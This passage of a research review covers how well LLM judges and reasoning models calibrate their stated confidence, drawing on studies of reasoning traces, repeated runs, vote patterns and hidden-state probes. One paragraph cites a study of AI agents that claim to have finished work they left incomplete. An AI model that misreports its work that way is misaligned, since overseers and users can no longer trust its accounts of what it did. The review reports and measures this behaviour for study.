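| TriviaQA, Qwen2.5 | 71.8% | 0.129 | 0.176 | 0.769 |
| TriviaQA, R1-Distill-Qwen | 72.7% | 0.042 | 0.157 | 0.782 |
| NonambigQA, Qwen2.5 | 51.7% | 0.297 | 0.303 | 0.720 |
| NonambigQA, R1-Distill-Qwen | 49.1% | 0.195 | 0.241 | 0.749 |

On TriviaQA, Qwen2.5 chose one of the top two confidence classes for more than 80% of its answers. R1-Distill-Qwen used more of the scale but rarely went below 55%. Its calibration improved much more than its ability to tell right answers from wrong ones.

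Yoon and colleagues report that the reasoning model did better on all three of calibration error, Brier score and AUROC in 33 of 36 comparisons. Their full tables show 32, because R1-Distill-Qwen had a higher calibration error than Qwen2.5 on the MMLU-Pro mathematics questions (0.105 against 0.094). The preprint also prints identical results for QwQ and the thinking mode of Qwen3 on all six sets, so at least one model's results are probably a copying error. Without those two models, the reasoning model did better on all three measures in 20 of 24 comparisons, which is still a strong result.

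The gain in calibration depends on how the prompt asks for confidence. When the models wrote a plain probability instead of choosing a class, R1-Distill-Qwen's calibration error on TriviaQA was 0.184, hardly better than Qwen2.5's 0.195. On NonambigQA, three of the four reasoning models had a higher calibration error than their non-reasoning counterparts, by varying amounts. The reasoning models still had the higher AUROC in all eight comparisons. A platform that asks its judge for a plain probability may therefore lose much of the calibration benefit but keep some of the ranking benefit.

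### Why long reasoning helps

Yoon and colleagues also stopped each model before its first word and then after every 10% of its trace, recording its answer and confidence each time. The reasoning models' calibration generally improved steadily along the trace. The ordinary models showed no such improvement, and on NonambigQA their Brier scores were best before any reasoning. Telling an ordinary judge to think step by step may therefore not make its stated confidence better calibrated.

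One trace shows how confidence can change while the answer stays the same. Asked which Athenian reformer set up the council of 500, R1-Distill-Qwen answered "Cleisthenes" wherever the trace was cut. Its confidence fell when the trace brought up Pericles as an alternative and rose again once the trace had ruled him out. One possible explanation, raised in *Read Your Own Mind* (2025), is that a model has to generate tokens exploring the possible answers before it can summarise its uncertainty reliably. Sampling many answers to the same question explores the possibilities in a similar way.

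To find out which parts of the trace matter, Yoon and colleagues edited R1-Distill-Qwen's traces and asked the model again for its answer and confidence. In one version, GPT-4.1 removed hedging phrases such as "I think" and "maybe". In another, it removed alternatives and backtracking and kept only the steps that supported the final answer. Both versions also lacked the closing passage in which R1-Distill-Qwen assessed its confidence, so the fair baseline for both is the second row of the table.

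| R1-Distill-Qwen's trace | TriviaQA, calibration error | TriviaQA, AUROC | NonambigQA, calibration error | NonambigQA, AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Complete | 0.042 | 0.782 | 0.195 | 0.749 |
| No confidence assessment | 0.063 | 0.763 | 0.187 | 0.718 |
| No assessment or hedging | 0.109 | 0.837 | 0.262 | 0.784 |
| No assessment, alternatives or backtracking | 0.161 | 0.734 | 0.341 | 0.728 |
| No reasoning | 0.150 | 0.689 | 0.359 | 0.618 |

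When Yoon and colleagues removed the alternatives and backtracking from the reasoning traces, calibration was about as bad as with no reasoning, although accuracy barely changed. A trace that argues only for its conclusion seems to leave the model as overconfident as no trace. However, in the example they print, removing the alternatives also removed the hedging phrases, so the two effects are hard to separate.

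Removing only the hedging phrases from the trace made calibration worse, but made confidence better at separating right answers from wrong ones. On TriviaQA, the model gave almost every answer a confidence of either 95% or 65%, and the answers at 95% were mostly right. Hedging had apparently lowered the model's confidence in its answers generally, rather than specifically in those most likely to be wrong.

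Ordinary models can learn this style of reasoning from examples. When Yoon and colleagues put three of R1-Distill-Qwen's traces in the prompts of three ordinary models, calibration error fell and AUROC rose for every model on both recall sets. GLM-4 changed the most, with calibration error falling from 0.338 to 0.126 on NonambigQA and from 0.150 to 0.029 on TriviaQA. But the baselines come from a two-turn prompt that worked badly for GLM-4. With the ordinary single-turn prompt, its errors were 0.246 and 0.084, so the examples still helped, but by less.

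### Better calibrated and still overconfident

Mei, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Reasoning about Uncertainty*, tested four reasoning models (Claude 3.7 Sonnet, DeepSeek-R1, Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking and o3-mini) on five question-answering benchmarks. On the harder ones, the models' stated confidence was typically above 85%, even for wrong answers. Calibration looked good only on the benchmarks where accuracy was high. Across benchmarks, the correlation between a model's accuracy and its calibration error was close to −1 for every model except Claude, for which it was −0.69.

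A model that reports nearly the same confidence everywhere would produce this pattern. If it always reports 90% and its accuracy $a$ is below that, its calibration error is

$$\text{ECE} = 0.9 - a,$$

which is 0.05 on a benchmark where it gets 85% right and 0.40 on one where it gets half right. The same judge could therefore seem well calibrated on a marketplace's easy listings and fail on the contested ones, where its confidence matters most.

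Mei and colleagues also varied how long Claude and o3-mini could reason. On average, more reasoning improved accuracy and calibration. On GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions, accuracy rose by 10.8 points and calibration error fell by 5.5 points between the low and high reasoning settings. On SimpleQA, which tests obscure facts, accuracy rose only slightly, and calibration error rose by more than accuracy did. The abstract's claim that models become more overconfident with deeper reasoning is therefore too broad.

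Some of the evidence for that statement comes from questions that a model got wrong at every setting. On these, o3-mini's calibration error rose by seven points and Claude's by two. Accuracy on these questions is zero by selection, so calibration error equals the mean stated confidence. Confidence therefore rose with reasoning even when the answer stayed wrong, but it may also have risen on questions that the models always got right, where a rise would improve calibration.

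*Thinking Out Loud* (2025) found that reasoning models answered "I don't know" significantly less often on tests of factual knowledge, which is another sign of overconfidence. A compliance judge that is allowed to return "unsure" could likewise do so less often after reasoning training, and a platform would then send fewer doubtful cases to a moderator.

Having a model review the reasoning trace sometimes improves calibration. Mei and colleagues gave the finished trace to a fresh copy of the same model, told it to look for flaws, and asked how likely the original answer was to be correct. Calibration improved for DeepSeek-R1 and o3-mini, especially on SimpleQA, but Claude became more overconfident, and the share of its answers with 90–95% confidence nearly doubled. A platform would need to test such a review on its own judge before relying on it.

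### Why the two sets of findings don't conflict

Yoon and colleagues compared reasoning models with ordinary ones. Mei and colleagues tested only reasoning models, so their results show that these models are overconfident but not that they are worse calibrated than ordinary ones. They also varied the amount of reasoning, but did not compare it with no reasoning at all.

Confidence can improve a great deal and still be much too high. On NonambigQA, R1-Distill-Qwen was right 49.1% of the time and had a calibration error of 0.195. If all of that error is overconfidence, its mean confidence was about 69%. The same calculation gives a mean confidence of about 81% for Qwen2.5, which was right 51.7% of the time. On that assumption, the reasoning model's confidence was about 10 points closer to its accuracy but still nearly 20 points too high.

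Both kinds of model also use only a few of the available confidence values. *Reported Confidence in LLMs Tracks Commitment More Than Correctness* gives an extreme case. Kumaran asked Gemma 4 31B, with thinking switched off, for a confidence score from 0 to 100. On MMLU-Pro, it gave 100 in 292 of 296 usable replies, although it was right on only 60% of those questions.

Suppose a judge uses only two values, 85% and 95%. Let $h_{+}$ be the share of its correct verdicts that get 95%, and $h_{-}$ the share of its wrong verdicts that do. Counting ties as half, its AUROC is

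$$
\begin{aligned}
\text{AUROC} &= h_{+}(1-h_{-}) + \tfrac{1}{2}\bigl[h_{+}h_{-} + (1-h_{+})(1-h_{-})\bigr] \\
&= \tfrac{1}{2} + \tfrac{1}{2}(h_{+} - h_{-}).
\end{aligned}
$$

If 90% of correct verdicts and 60% of wrong ones get 95%, and the rest get 85%, the AUROC is 0.65. The marketplace can then review either all the verdicts at 85% or none of them, so it can't pick out the most doubtful tenth. More confidence values would allow finer choices, but only if they carry information about errors.

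Clustering also makes some AUROC comparisons misleading. Yoon and colleagues found that non-reasoning models tended to state 95% confidence when the answer they had worked out was among the multiple-choice options. When it wasn't, they picked the nearest option and stated 85%. This raised their AUROC in the few comparisons where they beat reasoning models. A judge choosing between "violates" and "complies" can't use this cue, because both verdicts are always available.

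### One model with thinking on and off

Most of Yoon and colleagues' model pairs differ in training as well as in how they reason. Testing R1-Distill-Qwen with and without its reasoning avoids this problem. On TriviaQA, its calibration error was 0.150 when it was stopped before reasoning and 0.042 after a complete trace. But a model trained to reason before every answer may do unusually badly when made to skip that step. Qwen3-32B is designed to work with or without thinking. When it gave its confidence as a phrase alone, thinking reduced its calibration error on TriviaQA from 0.169 to 0.079 and raised its AUROC from 0.673 to 0.778. Its non-thinking mode still worked step by step, so this result does not compare thinking with answering directly.

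Kumaran did test direct answers, telling the larger Qwen3-235B to answer multiple-choice questions either with only the chosen option or after thinking. In a separate request, the model was given its own answer, along with any reasoning trace, and rated its confidence on a ten-class scale. On a multiple-choice version of SimpleQA, AUROC was 0.557 without thinking and 0.54 with it. On MMLU-Pro, it was 0.645 without thinking and 0.70 with it. The figures without thinking have a margin of error of about 0.05 either way, so the SimpleQA results show no difference and the MMLU-Pro results suggest a modest gain. Thinking may help stated confidence more on questions a model can work out than on those that require recalling a fact.

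Kumaran then tested what stated confidence measures. In a third request, the model saw its answer again and chose whether to show it to a user or abstain. For each model and set of questions, he compared how well the earlier stated confidence predicted the two outcomes:

$$\Delta = \text{AUROC}_{\text{abstention}} - \text{AUROC}_{\text{correctness}}.$$

Stated confidence predicted whether a model would stand by its answer better than it predicted whether the answer was right, and reasoning didn't change this. The median $\Delta$ was 0.13 for models answering directly and 0.16 for reasoning models, with no significant difference between the groups. One might expect $\Delta$ to be near zero if stated confidence were mainly an estimate of correctness.

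Kumaran considers whether $\Delta$ could be positive even if stated confidence were only a noisy estimate of correctness. If a model abstained whenever that estimate fell below a threshold, the estimate would predict abstention better than correctness because the model used it to decide when to abstain. To test this, he removed the part of stated confidence explained by the answer's token probability. For direct answers, the remainder still predicted abstention (median AUROC 0.64) but predicted correctness no better than chance (median 0.49). Stated confidence therefore contains something besides an estimate of correctness. The test is less informative for reasoning models, because their token probabilities are too extreme to measure the evidence well.

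A marketplace might have its judge output both a confidence figure and a recommendation on whether a moderator should check the case. These results suggest that the two outputs would be largely redundant, so their agreement would not be independent evidence that the verdict is right.

Whether to use stated confidence or token probability may depend on whether the judge reasons first. For direct answers in Kumaran's study, token probability separated right from wrong answers better than stated confidence did, with AUROCs of 0.62 to 0.80 against 0.51 to 0.68. After reasoning, stated confidence did better in four of seven comparisons. In Chegini and colleagues' safety test, reasoning removed most of token probability's lead over stated confidence at a 1% false-alarm rate. Stated confidence becomes relatively more useful after reasoning partly because token probability gets worse.

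### Does the wording of a trace match the model's own uncertainty?

A moderator who reads a judge's trace may also take its tone as a sign of confidence. Gani, Meskin and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying Faithful Confidence Expression in Large Reasoning Models*, compared the tone of each step with three internal measures of confidence. These came from the model's hidden states (its internal activations), its token probabilities, and the share of resampled continuations that agreed with the step. A separate language model rated how decisive each step sounded, from 0 to 1. For a step with decisiveness $D$ and internal confidence $C$, the match is

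$$F = 1 - |D - C|.$$

LegalBench, a set of legal reasoning tasks, is the closest of their five benchmarks to judging compliance. The table lists it alongside Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very hard expert questions.

| Model and benchmark | Accuracy | Decisiveness | Hidden states | Token probabilities | Resampling |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1-8B, legal | 76.2% | 0.67 | 0.70 | 0.67 | 0.75 |
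| DeepSeek-R1-8B, expert | 6.3% | 0.68 | 0.71 | 0.73 | 0.65 |
| QwQ-32B, legal | 82.3% | 0.62 | 0.77 | 0.74 | 0.81 |
| QwQ-32B, expert | 11.2% | 0.55 | 0.82 | 0.61 | 0.70 |

The tone of a reasoning trace is a poor guide to whether the answer is right. DeepSeek-R1-8B's traces sounded as confident on the expert questions, where its answers were nearly always wrong, as on the legal ones. QwQ-32B's traces sounded only slightly less confident on the expert questions, although its accuracy fell by 71 points.

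The averages for legal reasoning are close together, but tone and internal confidence differ more within individual traces. The overall match between the two on LegalBench was 0.68 to 0.79, depending on the model and the internal measure, so they typically differed by 20 to 30 points. The three internal measures also gave different results, which makes it hard to say how confident an honest tone would have been.

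Gani and colleagues also used mathematics and science questions to compare two ordinary models with versions trained on long reasoning traces. After the training, Llama-3.1-8B's text contained more hesitation and self-questioning, and its decisiveness on SuperGPQA fell from 0.80 to 0.46. But its confidence measured from hidden states rose from 0.84 to 0.89.

This may help explain Yoon and colleagues' odd result with hedging phrases. If reasoning models hedge routinely, the hedges could lower stated confidence by a similar amount on many answers. That would correct overconfidence on average but do little to identify errors, and it could make a model underconfident on easy cases. Gani and colleagues rated the wording of traces but did not ask for a final confidence figure, so no experiment has tested this link directly.

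### From factual questions to rules

Few results concern judges. In Tian and colleagues' test, DeepSeek-R1's stated confidence was better calibrated than GPT-4.1's. This fits the pattern in question answering, but the models differ in much more than reasoning. Chegini and colleagues switched reasoning on and off in a single safety judge but did not measure its calibration. The main claim, that stated confidence is better calibrated after reasoning, therefore lacks a direct test in a compliance judge.

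There are reasons to expect a smaller benefit for rules. In the question about Athens, R1-Distill-Qwen could reject Pericles because he lived too late. A judge can't reject one reading of a vague rule in the same way. The ginger tea listing breaks the ban only if an anecdote counts as a medical claim, and thinking about it for longer may not settle which reading the policy team intended. Let $r$ stand for a reading of the rule. The chance that the policy team would call the listing a violation is

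$$P(\text{violation}) = \sum_{r} P(r)\,P(\text{violation} \mid r).$$

Suppose there is a 60% chance that the broad reading of the rule is the intended one. The listing has a 98% chance of being a violation under the broad reading and a 5% chance under the narrow one. The overall probability of a violation is then $0.6 \times 0.98 + 0.4 \times 0.05$, or about 61%. If the judge adopts the broad reading early in its trace and reports 98%, it is overconfident by 37 points, even though its reasoning under that reading may be sound. The question "How likely is your verdict to be correct?" leaves it unclear whether the judge should account for its doubt about which reading is intended.

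When labellers disagree about a rule, an improvement in a judge's confidence can look like a failure. If considering both readings of the rule makes the judge less confident, its calibration may improve against a randomly drawn rater but get worse against the majority label. The question-answering studies mostly avoid this problem. NonambigQA, as its name suggests, contains only unambiguous questions, and Mei and colleagues limit their study to questions with a single true answer.

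How low a model's confidence can sensibly go also depends on the number of possible answers. On an open question, a model can sensibly give its best guess 20% confidence. A judge with two verdicts should never go below 50%, because the other verdict would then be the better choice. The lower five of Yoon and colleagues' ten confidence classes are therefore useless for such a judge. Since the reasoning model they examined most closely rarely went below 55% even on open questions, much of its improvement must have come from moving answers out of the top classes. A compliance judge could also move answers out of those classes, but only if its reasoning treats the opposite verdict as a real possibility. Mentioning the other side in the trace is not enough, since Xu's fact-checking judges often listed evidence for both sides and still committed to one.

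## Can repeated runs or internal activations show the doubt that one verdict hides?

Running a judge several times on the same case reveals some of the doubt that a single reasoned verdict hides, because different traces can reach different conclusions, but it doesn't reveal mistakes that every trace makes. A probe trained on the judge's internal activations can be much better calibrated from a single run, but it is only slightly better than other measures at telling right verdicts from wrong ones. The evidence on reasoning itself comes from question answering, and the evidence on better methods comes from judges that compare two responses.

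### What agreement measures

Using the agreement rate as confidence assumes that an unsure judge gives differing verdicts.

Suppose 70% of the traces a judge would write about the ginger tea end in "violates". The standard error of the observed share over $k$ runs is $\sqrt{0.7 \times 0.3 / k}$, or about 14 percentage points for ten runs, so ten runs estimate the share only roughly. But the chance that all ten return "violates" is $0.7^{10}$, or about 3%, so they will almost always reveal the judge's doubt through at least one different verdict.

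Strong judges usually give the same verdict when rerun. In *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents* (2026), Claude Opus 4.8 judged whether an AI agent had admitted that its work was incomplete, failed to mention it, or claimed to have finished. It gave the same verdict in all eight runs on 91.1% of the 774 cases. In 43 of the 69 split cases, the runs disagreed about whether the agent had made a false claim or only left something out. Disagreement can therefore point to an unclear line between two categories, but the test did not measure whether the verdicts were correct.

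### Reasoning makes wrong answers more alike

*Reasoning Concentrates Errors, and Self-Consistency Never Notices* (Althoubi, 2026) tested how reasoning affects agreement between repeated answers by switching reasoning on and off in Qwen3-8B and Qwen3-32B. It also tested two Olmo-3 reasoning models and two ordinary Gemma-3 models, making eight models if each Qwen3 mode is counted separately. Each model answered 1,171 problems eight times, for a total of 74,944 samples. Three of the five benchmarks were open-answer mathematics, and the other two were multiple choice.

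With reasoning switched off, the Qwen3 models still wrote about 1,400 tokens per problem, compared with 6,300 with it on. The study therefore compares long reasoning with shorter reasoning, not with direct answers.

Althoubi's main measure is the collision index, the chance that two wrong answers to the same problem coincide. If $n$ of the runs are wrong and $n_a$ of them give the particular wrong answer $a$, the index is

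$$C = \sum_a \frac{n_a(n_a-1)}{n(n-1)}.$$

If four of six wrong runs give 12 and the other two give 15, the index is $(4 \times 3 + 2 \times 1)/(6 \times 5)$, or 0.47. Reasoning raised the average index in all ten comparisons.

| Benchmark | Qwen3-8B, reasoning off → on | Qwen3-32B, reasoning off → on |
|---|---|---|
| MATH-500 | 0.379 → 0.509 | 0.297 → 0.487 |
| AIME | 0.141 → 0.263 | 0.096 → 0.193 |
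| AMC | 0.218 → 0.253 | 0.163 → 0.594 |
| GPQA-Diamond (4 options) | 0.650 → 0.771 | 0.609 → 0.744 |
| MMLU-Pro (10 options) | 0.601 → 0.748 | 0.590 → 0.771 |

On the mathematics benchmarks, the models produced far fewer distinct answers when they reasoned. Qwen3-8B gave 339 distinct answers on MATH-500 with reasoning and 522 without. On the multiple-choice benchmarks, both modes used every option, so the rise came from wrong answers concentrating on fewer options.

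Reasoning also changes which problems a model gets wrong, which could have distorted the comparison. Althoubi therefore repeated it on problems where both modes made at least two errors. The index rose in all nine comparisons that had enough such problems, by a median of 0.124. Many of the individual differences are uncertain because these sets are small, so the main evidence is that the index rose every time. The nine comparisons involve only two underlying models.

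### Why voting suffers less than expected

A majority vote can discard scattered errors but not an error that most runs share, so concentrated errors should make voting less useful. However, reasoning also reduced the share of problems that most runs got wrong, from an average of 36.9% to 13.6%, with a drop in all ten comparisons.

These effects roughly cancelled out. On MATH-500, moving from one run to a vote of eight raised accuracy by 1.1 points for the four reasoning models and 3.5 points for the four others. But the reasoning models were already closer to 100%. As a share of the possible improvement,

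$$\frac{\text{acc}_8 - \text{acc}_1}{1 - \text{acc}_1},$$

both groups gained about 0.25. When only a minority of runs were right, the vote recovered the right answer for 9.8% of problems with the reasoning models and 14.4% with the others. That fits the idea that concentrated errors weaken voting, but the difference could be due to chance.

Agreement was also slightly worse at separating right from wrong answers when the Qwen3 models reasoned. On the four benchmarks other than MATH-500, taken together, its AUROC fell from 0.869 to 0.805 for the 8B model and from 0.893 to 0.830 for the 32B model. Looking at each benchmark separately, agreement did better with reasoning off on only three of five. It was still the strongest single signal that Althoubi tested.

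### When a more probable answer is more likely to be wrong

Althoubi also fitted a score for each model that combined six signals, including agreement, output length and the answer's log-probability, to predict whether an answer was right. For Qwen3-8B, the weight on the answer's log-probability was +0.129 with reasoning off and −0.176 with it on. With reasoning on, a more probable answer therefore counted as evidence of error rather than correctness.

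This fits the explanation that the answer is already settled in the trace, so the probability measures how firmly the trace settled it. For Qwen3-32B, though, the weight was negative in both modes, at −0.080 without reasoning and −0.379 with it. Althoubi claims a reversal only for the 8B model.

Even there, the weight describes the effect of the answer's probability when the other five signals stay the same. It doesn't show that the probability alone would rank wrong answers above right ones. The weights also come without margins of error.

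Giving more weight to votes from more confident runs did not help either. Althoubi tried seven ways of weighting votes on eight models and five benchmarks, and none of the 280 combinations significantly beat a plain majority vote. The weighted vote chose the same answer as the majority vote 98.5% of the time.

### With two verdicts, how often is every run wrong?

If a judge can return only "violates" or "complies", all wrong verdicts on a case are the same, so the collision index is always 1, with or without reasoning. For a compliance judge, the useful measure is how often every run on a case is wrong. This is an inference from Althoubi's study, not one of its results. Althoubi withdrew a measure of unanimously wrong problems because it depended on how much room each model had to improve.

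Let $e$ be the probability that a single run of a judge reaches the wrong verdict on a given case. The chance that all $k$ runs are wrong, averaged over cases, is $\mathbb{E}[e^k]$. Suppose two judges are each right 80% of the time. The first has a 20% chance of error on every case, so five runs are all wrong on 0.03% of cases. The second is always wrong on a fifth of the cases and always right on the rest, so five runs are all wrong on 20% of cases. Because the second judge's runs always agree, repeating them reveals none of its errors.

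The correlation between the errors of two runs shows where a judge falls between these extremes:

$$\rho = \frac{\mathrm{Var}(e)}{\bar{e}(1-\bar{e})},$$

where $\bar{e}$ is the average error rate. Yang, Hou and Yang (2026), in *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement*, estimated it for judges that chose which of two responses better followed an instruction. It was 0.94 to 0.97 for Qwen3 judges and 0.66 to 0.71 for MiniMax judges. The smallest Qwen3 judge was right 46.3% of the time with one vote and 48.2% with five.

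Yang and colleagues assumed that $e$ follows a beta distribution, which predicted the accuracy of majority votes to within two points. Under the same assumption, the chance that all $k$ runs are wrong is

$$\prod_{j=0}^{k-1} \frac{\bar{e}s + j}{s + j}, \qquad s = \frac{1}{\rho} - 1.$$

For a judge that is right 80% of the time, this gives:

| Correlation between errors | Cases where all five runs are wrong |
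|---|---|
| 0 | 0.03% |
| 0.7 (similar to MiniMax) | 10.8% |
| 0.95 (similar to Qwen3) | 18.4% |

At a correlation of 0.95, five runs would therefore agree on most of the judge's mistakes. Yang and colleagues did not compare judges with and without reasoning, so the effect of reasoning on this correlation is unknown. Reasoning could reduce the number of unanimous errors while making them a larger share of all errors. Suppose a judge's majority verdict is wrong on 20 listings without reasoning, ten of them unanimously, and on 12 with reasoning, nine of them unanimously. With reasoning, a moderator who checks only the split votes would miss nine errors instead of ten, but catch a quarter of the errors instead of half.

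### Unanimous errors in question answering

Unanimous answers to hard questions are often wrong. *Unanimously Wrong* (2026) collected eight candidate answers to each medical question. On three benchmarks, all eight agreed on 55% to 59% of the questions, and 13% to 22% of those unanimous answers were wrong. On a set of expert-level questions, 79% of the unanimous answers were wrong.

A model's consistent answers can be more reliable than its inconsistent ones even when most of its errors are consistent. Zhang, Gondara and Novikova (2026), in *When Judges Agree and Are Wrong*, asked GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.5 financial questions in several versions, for example with the options reordered or the wording changed. Almost 90% of answers were highly consistent across versions, and only 5.8% of those were wrong, compared with about 34% of the inconsistent ones. Because the consistent group was so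 much larger, it still contained 60% of the wrong answers. A platform that reviewed only inconsistent answers would check the ones most likely to be wrong but miss most of the errors.

If a model systematically prefers a wrong answer, running it more times measures that preference more precisely but doesn't correct it. Zhang, Tang and colleagues (2026) found in *Decomposing Wrong-Consensus Agreement in LLM Self-Consistency* that a fixed preference for particular answers to each question explained nearly all the agreement on wrong answers in five open-weight models, but less of it in GPT-4.1.

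Different models share fewer errors, but their votes are not independent either. Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, measured an average error correlation of 0.21 among ten judges. They calculated that these judges provided about as much information as 3.5 independent ones. The usual formula, $k/(1+(k-1)\rho)$ for $k$ judges with average error correlation $\rho$, gives the same figure. For ten runs of one judge with a correlation of 0.95, it gives only 1.05.

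New evidence can expose some unanimous errors. *Unanimously Wrong* also repeated the questions with retrieved evidence against the agreed answer. Wrong answers changed in 14% to 27% of cases, and right answers in 3% to 6%. An instruction to play devil's advocate, without new evidence, changed none of the 746 answers tested. A marketplace could try a similar check by showing its judge past rulings that support the opposite verdict.

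### Learning from the full pattern of votes

A majority vote gives the same verdict whether the split is 5–4 or 9–0. *Distribution-Calibrated Inference Time Compute for Thinking LLM-as-a-Judge* (Dadkhahi, Trabelsi and colleagues, 2025; presented at the machine-learning conference ICML in 2026) describes a method that uses labelled cases to learn how to interpret each pattern of votes. The method is for reasoning judges that compare two responses and may declare a tie.

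Suppose $n$ runs give $c_+$ votes for the first response, $c_-$ for the second and $c_0$ for a tie. The method computes the margin between the responses and the frequency of ties:

$$s = \tfrac{1}{2}\log\frac{c_+ + 1}{c_- + 1}, \qquad t = \log\frac{c_0 + 1}{n + 1}.$$

It then turns them into probabilities:

$$p(+) = \frac{e^{\beta s}}{Z}, \quad p(-) = \frac{e^{-\beta s}}{Z}, \quad p(0) = \frac{e^{\eta_0 + \gamma t}}{Z},$$

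where $Z$ makes the three sum to 1. Dadkhahi and colleagues fit $\beta$, $\eta_0$ and $\gamma$ on the labelled cases by minimising a version of the Brier score for ordered outcomes. The final decision minimises the expected error, counting a reversed preference as twice as bad as a mistake involving a tie. This means choosing a response only if its probability exceeds one half, and otherwise declaring a tie.

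The same formula could work for a compliance judge that may return "unsure". Suppose 12 runs give six votes for "violates", two for "complies" and four for "unsure". A plain vote would return "violates". If all three fitted parameters equalled 1, the probabilities would be 47% for "violates", 20% for "complies" and 32% for "unsure", so the method would return "unsure".

With 12 runs of Gemini 2.5 Flash, the method beat majority voting on all eight tasks, including these five.

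| Task | Majority vote, accuracy | Fitted to vote pattern, accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Following precise instructions | 53.0% | 60.5% |
| Safety | 63.0% | 72.3% |
| Factuality | 42.4% | 56.6% |
| Mathematics | 63.5% | 72.3% |
| English–German translation | 46.7% | 51.6% |

These results measure the quality of the decisions, not the calibration error of the probabilities. Much of the gain probably comes from handling ties better. If a compliance judge has only two verdicts, the formula reduces to

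$$p(\text{violates}) = \frac{(c_+ + 1)^\beta}{(c_+ + 1)^\beta + (c_- + 1)^\beta}.$$

For any positive $\beta$, this favours whichever verdict has more votes, so the decision is the same as a majority vote. Fitting $\beta$ can still improve calibration. A 10–0 vote gives 92% confidence when $\beta = 1$ and 77% when $\beta = 0.5$, so a platform can choose $\beta$ to match the confidence to how often its judge's unanimous verdicts are right. But every 10–0 vote gets the same confidence, so the platform can't use it to tell which unanimous verdicts are wrong.

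The only model output the method needs is the verdict, so it works with commercial models whose probabilities aren't available. It requires several runs per case and a small labelled set. On two representative tasks, the benefit of more labels levelled off after 60 to 80 examples.

Parameters fitted on translation tasks usually worked poorly on the other tasks, and vice versa. Small changes to the prompt moved Gemini 2.5 Flash's tie rate from 12.4% to 37.6%, so a platform should check the fit whenever it rewords its instructions.

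### Reading the judge's hidden states

Radharapu, Saxena and colleagues (2025), in *Calibrating LLM Judges*, estimate confidence from a single run. They take the judge's hidden state $h$ (its internal activations) at the last token, from a layer near the middle of most of the models, and train a linear probe on it:

$$\hat{p} = w \cdot h + b,$$

limited to values between 0 and 1. The training target is 1 if the judge's verdict was correct and 0 if it was wrong. The probe learns the weights $w$ and the constant $b$ by minimising the Brier score on 4,000 labelled comparisons. The judge itself doesn't change. Its prompt asks it to express any uncertainty in its trace, so the probe may pick up on the wording as well as on doubt that the judge never writes down.

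On most of the harder tests, the probe had a much lower calibration error than stated confidence or the agreement rate over ten runs. The table shows two of the prompted judges. The probe's training data included examples from PPE Correctness, but none from JudgeBench or RewardBench.

| Judge and benchmark | Stated confidence | Agreement rate | Probe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 70B, PPE Correctness | 0.131 | 0.202 | 0.025 |
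| Llama 70B, JudgeBench | 0.145 | 0.224 | 0.077 |
| Llama 70B, RewardBench | 0.045 | 0.041 | 0.067 |
| Qwen 32B, PPE Correctness | 0.108 | 0.137 | 0.028 |
| Qwen 32B, JudgeBench | 0.107 | 0.198 | 0.059 |
| Qwen 32B, RewardBench | 0.027 | 0.035 | 0.106 |

The comparison gives the probe an advantage, because it was trained on 4,000 labels while the other two measures used none. A platform could also use those labels to correct the agreement rate. Each judge would need a different correction, since the agreement rate tended to be overconfident for Llama and underconfident for Qwen.

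The probe helped much less with telling right verdicts from wrong ones. On JudgeBench, its AUROC was 0.581 for Llama 70B, compared with 0.580 for stated confidence, and 0.712 for Qwen 32B, compared with 0.692. For GPT-OSS-20B, stated confidence did better. Part of the calibration gain may therefore come from learning roughly how accurate the judge is on average. Llama 70B was right on 64% of JudgeBench cases, so reporting 64% confidence in every verdict would have given almost no calibration error.

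This could also explain the poor results on RewardBench, where both judges were right at least about 90% of the time. A probe that learned a lower average accuracy from its training data would be underconfident there. Radharapu and colleagues describe the probe's estimates as conservative and suggest that this suits settings where false positives are harmful.

Some errors may be impossible to detect from the judge's output. Althoubi derives an upper limit on AUROC for a model that either knows an answer or guesses at random, since nothing in its output separates lucky guesses from unlucky ones. For two equally likely verdicts and accuracy $a$, his formula becomes

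$$\text{AUROC}_{\max} = \frac{3}{2} - \frac{1}{2a}.$$

The limit is 0.72 for a judge that is right 64% of the time and 0.875 for one that is right 80%. On this assumption, the probe for Llama 70B still scored well below its limit.

The probe needs about a tenth of the computation of ten runs, but it requires access to the hidden states, which commercial models rarely provide. A platform may also have to retrain the probe whenever the judge changes. Because the probe doesn't depend on votes, it might assign low confidence in some cases where every run gives the same wrong verdict. Repeated runs cannot reveal these errors, and Radharapu and colleagues did not test whether the probe can.

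## Does a larger reasoning budget improve or damage calibration?

A larger reasoning budget improves an overconfident model's calibration when accuracy rises by more than confidence does. This has happened mainly on questions that take several steps to answer. Where accuracy barely changed, calibration mostly stayed the same or got worse. No study has yet measured how the budget affects a compliance judge's calibration, so the evidence comes from question answering, numerical estimates and multiple-choice decisions.

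### Why the budget should come from outside

A model that chooses how much to reason writes more about hard cases, so comparing its long traces with its short ones also compares hard cases with easy ones. Suppose a judge writes 500 tokens on clear listings and gets 95% right, but writes 3,000 tokens on contested listings and gets 65% right. The judge makes more errors when it reasons longer, but limiting it to 500 tokens on the contested listings might lower its accuracy on them to 55%. To measure the effect of reasoning, a researcher has to set the budget and run the same cases at each level.

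Comparing budgets and comparing traces of different lengths can give opposite results. *Concise-9B* (2026) found that larger budgets made two models more accurate on hard problems, although longer traces were less often correct on most of its benchmarks. Qin and Andriushchenko (2026) found something similar for forecasting in *QuantSightBench*. They asked models for ranges that should contain the true figure 90% of the time. The ranges contained it about 86% of the time when a model chose to search for news once, and 65% when it chose to search five times, probably because it searched more on harder questions. But most models' ranges improved when the researchers raised the effort setting.

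Researchers impose reasoning budgets by cutting the trace at a token limit, choosing an effort setting, asking for more steps in the prompt, or making the model continue after it has finished. These methods may not have the same effect. A length penalty in training, as in *StartLux-Decision* (2026), changes the model itself. A comparison between budgets also fails if the budget affects which cases get a usable answer, because the accuracy figures then describe different cases.

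### How more reasoning can widen the gap

The overconfidence gap is mean confidence minus accuracy, so a change of budget alters it by

$$\Delta\text{gap} = \Delta\text{confidence} - \Delta\text{accuracy}.$$

Suppose a judge starts with 80% accuracy and 85% mean confidence, a gap of five percentage points. A larger reasoning budget can widen that gap whether accuracy rises or falls.

| Effect of the larger budget | Accuracy | Mean confidence | Gap |
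|---|---|---|---|
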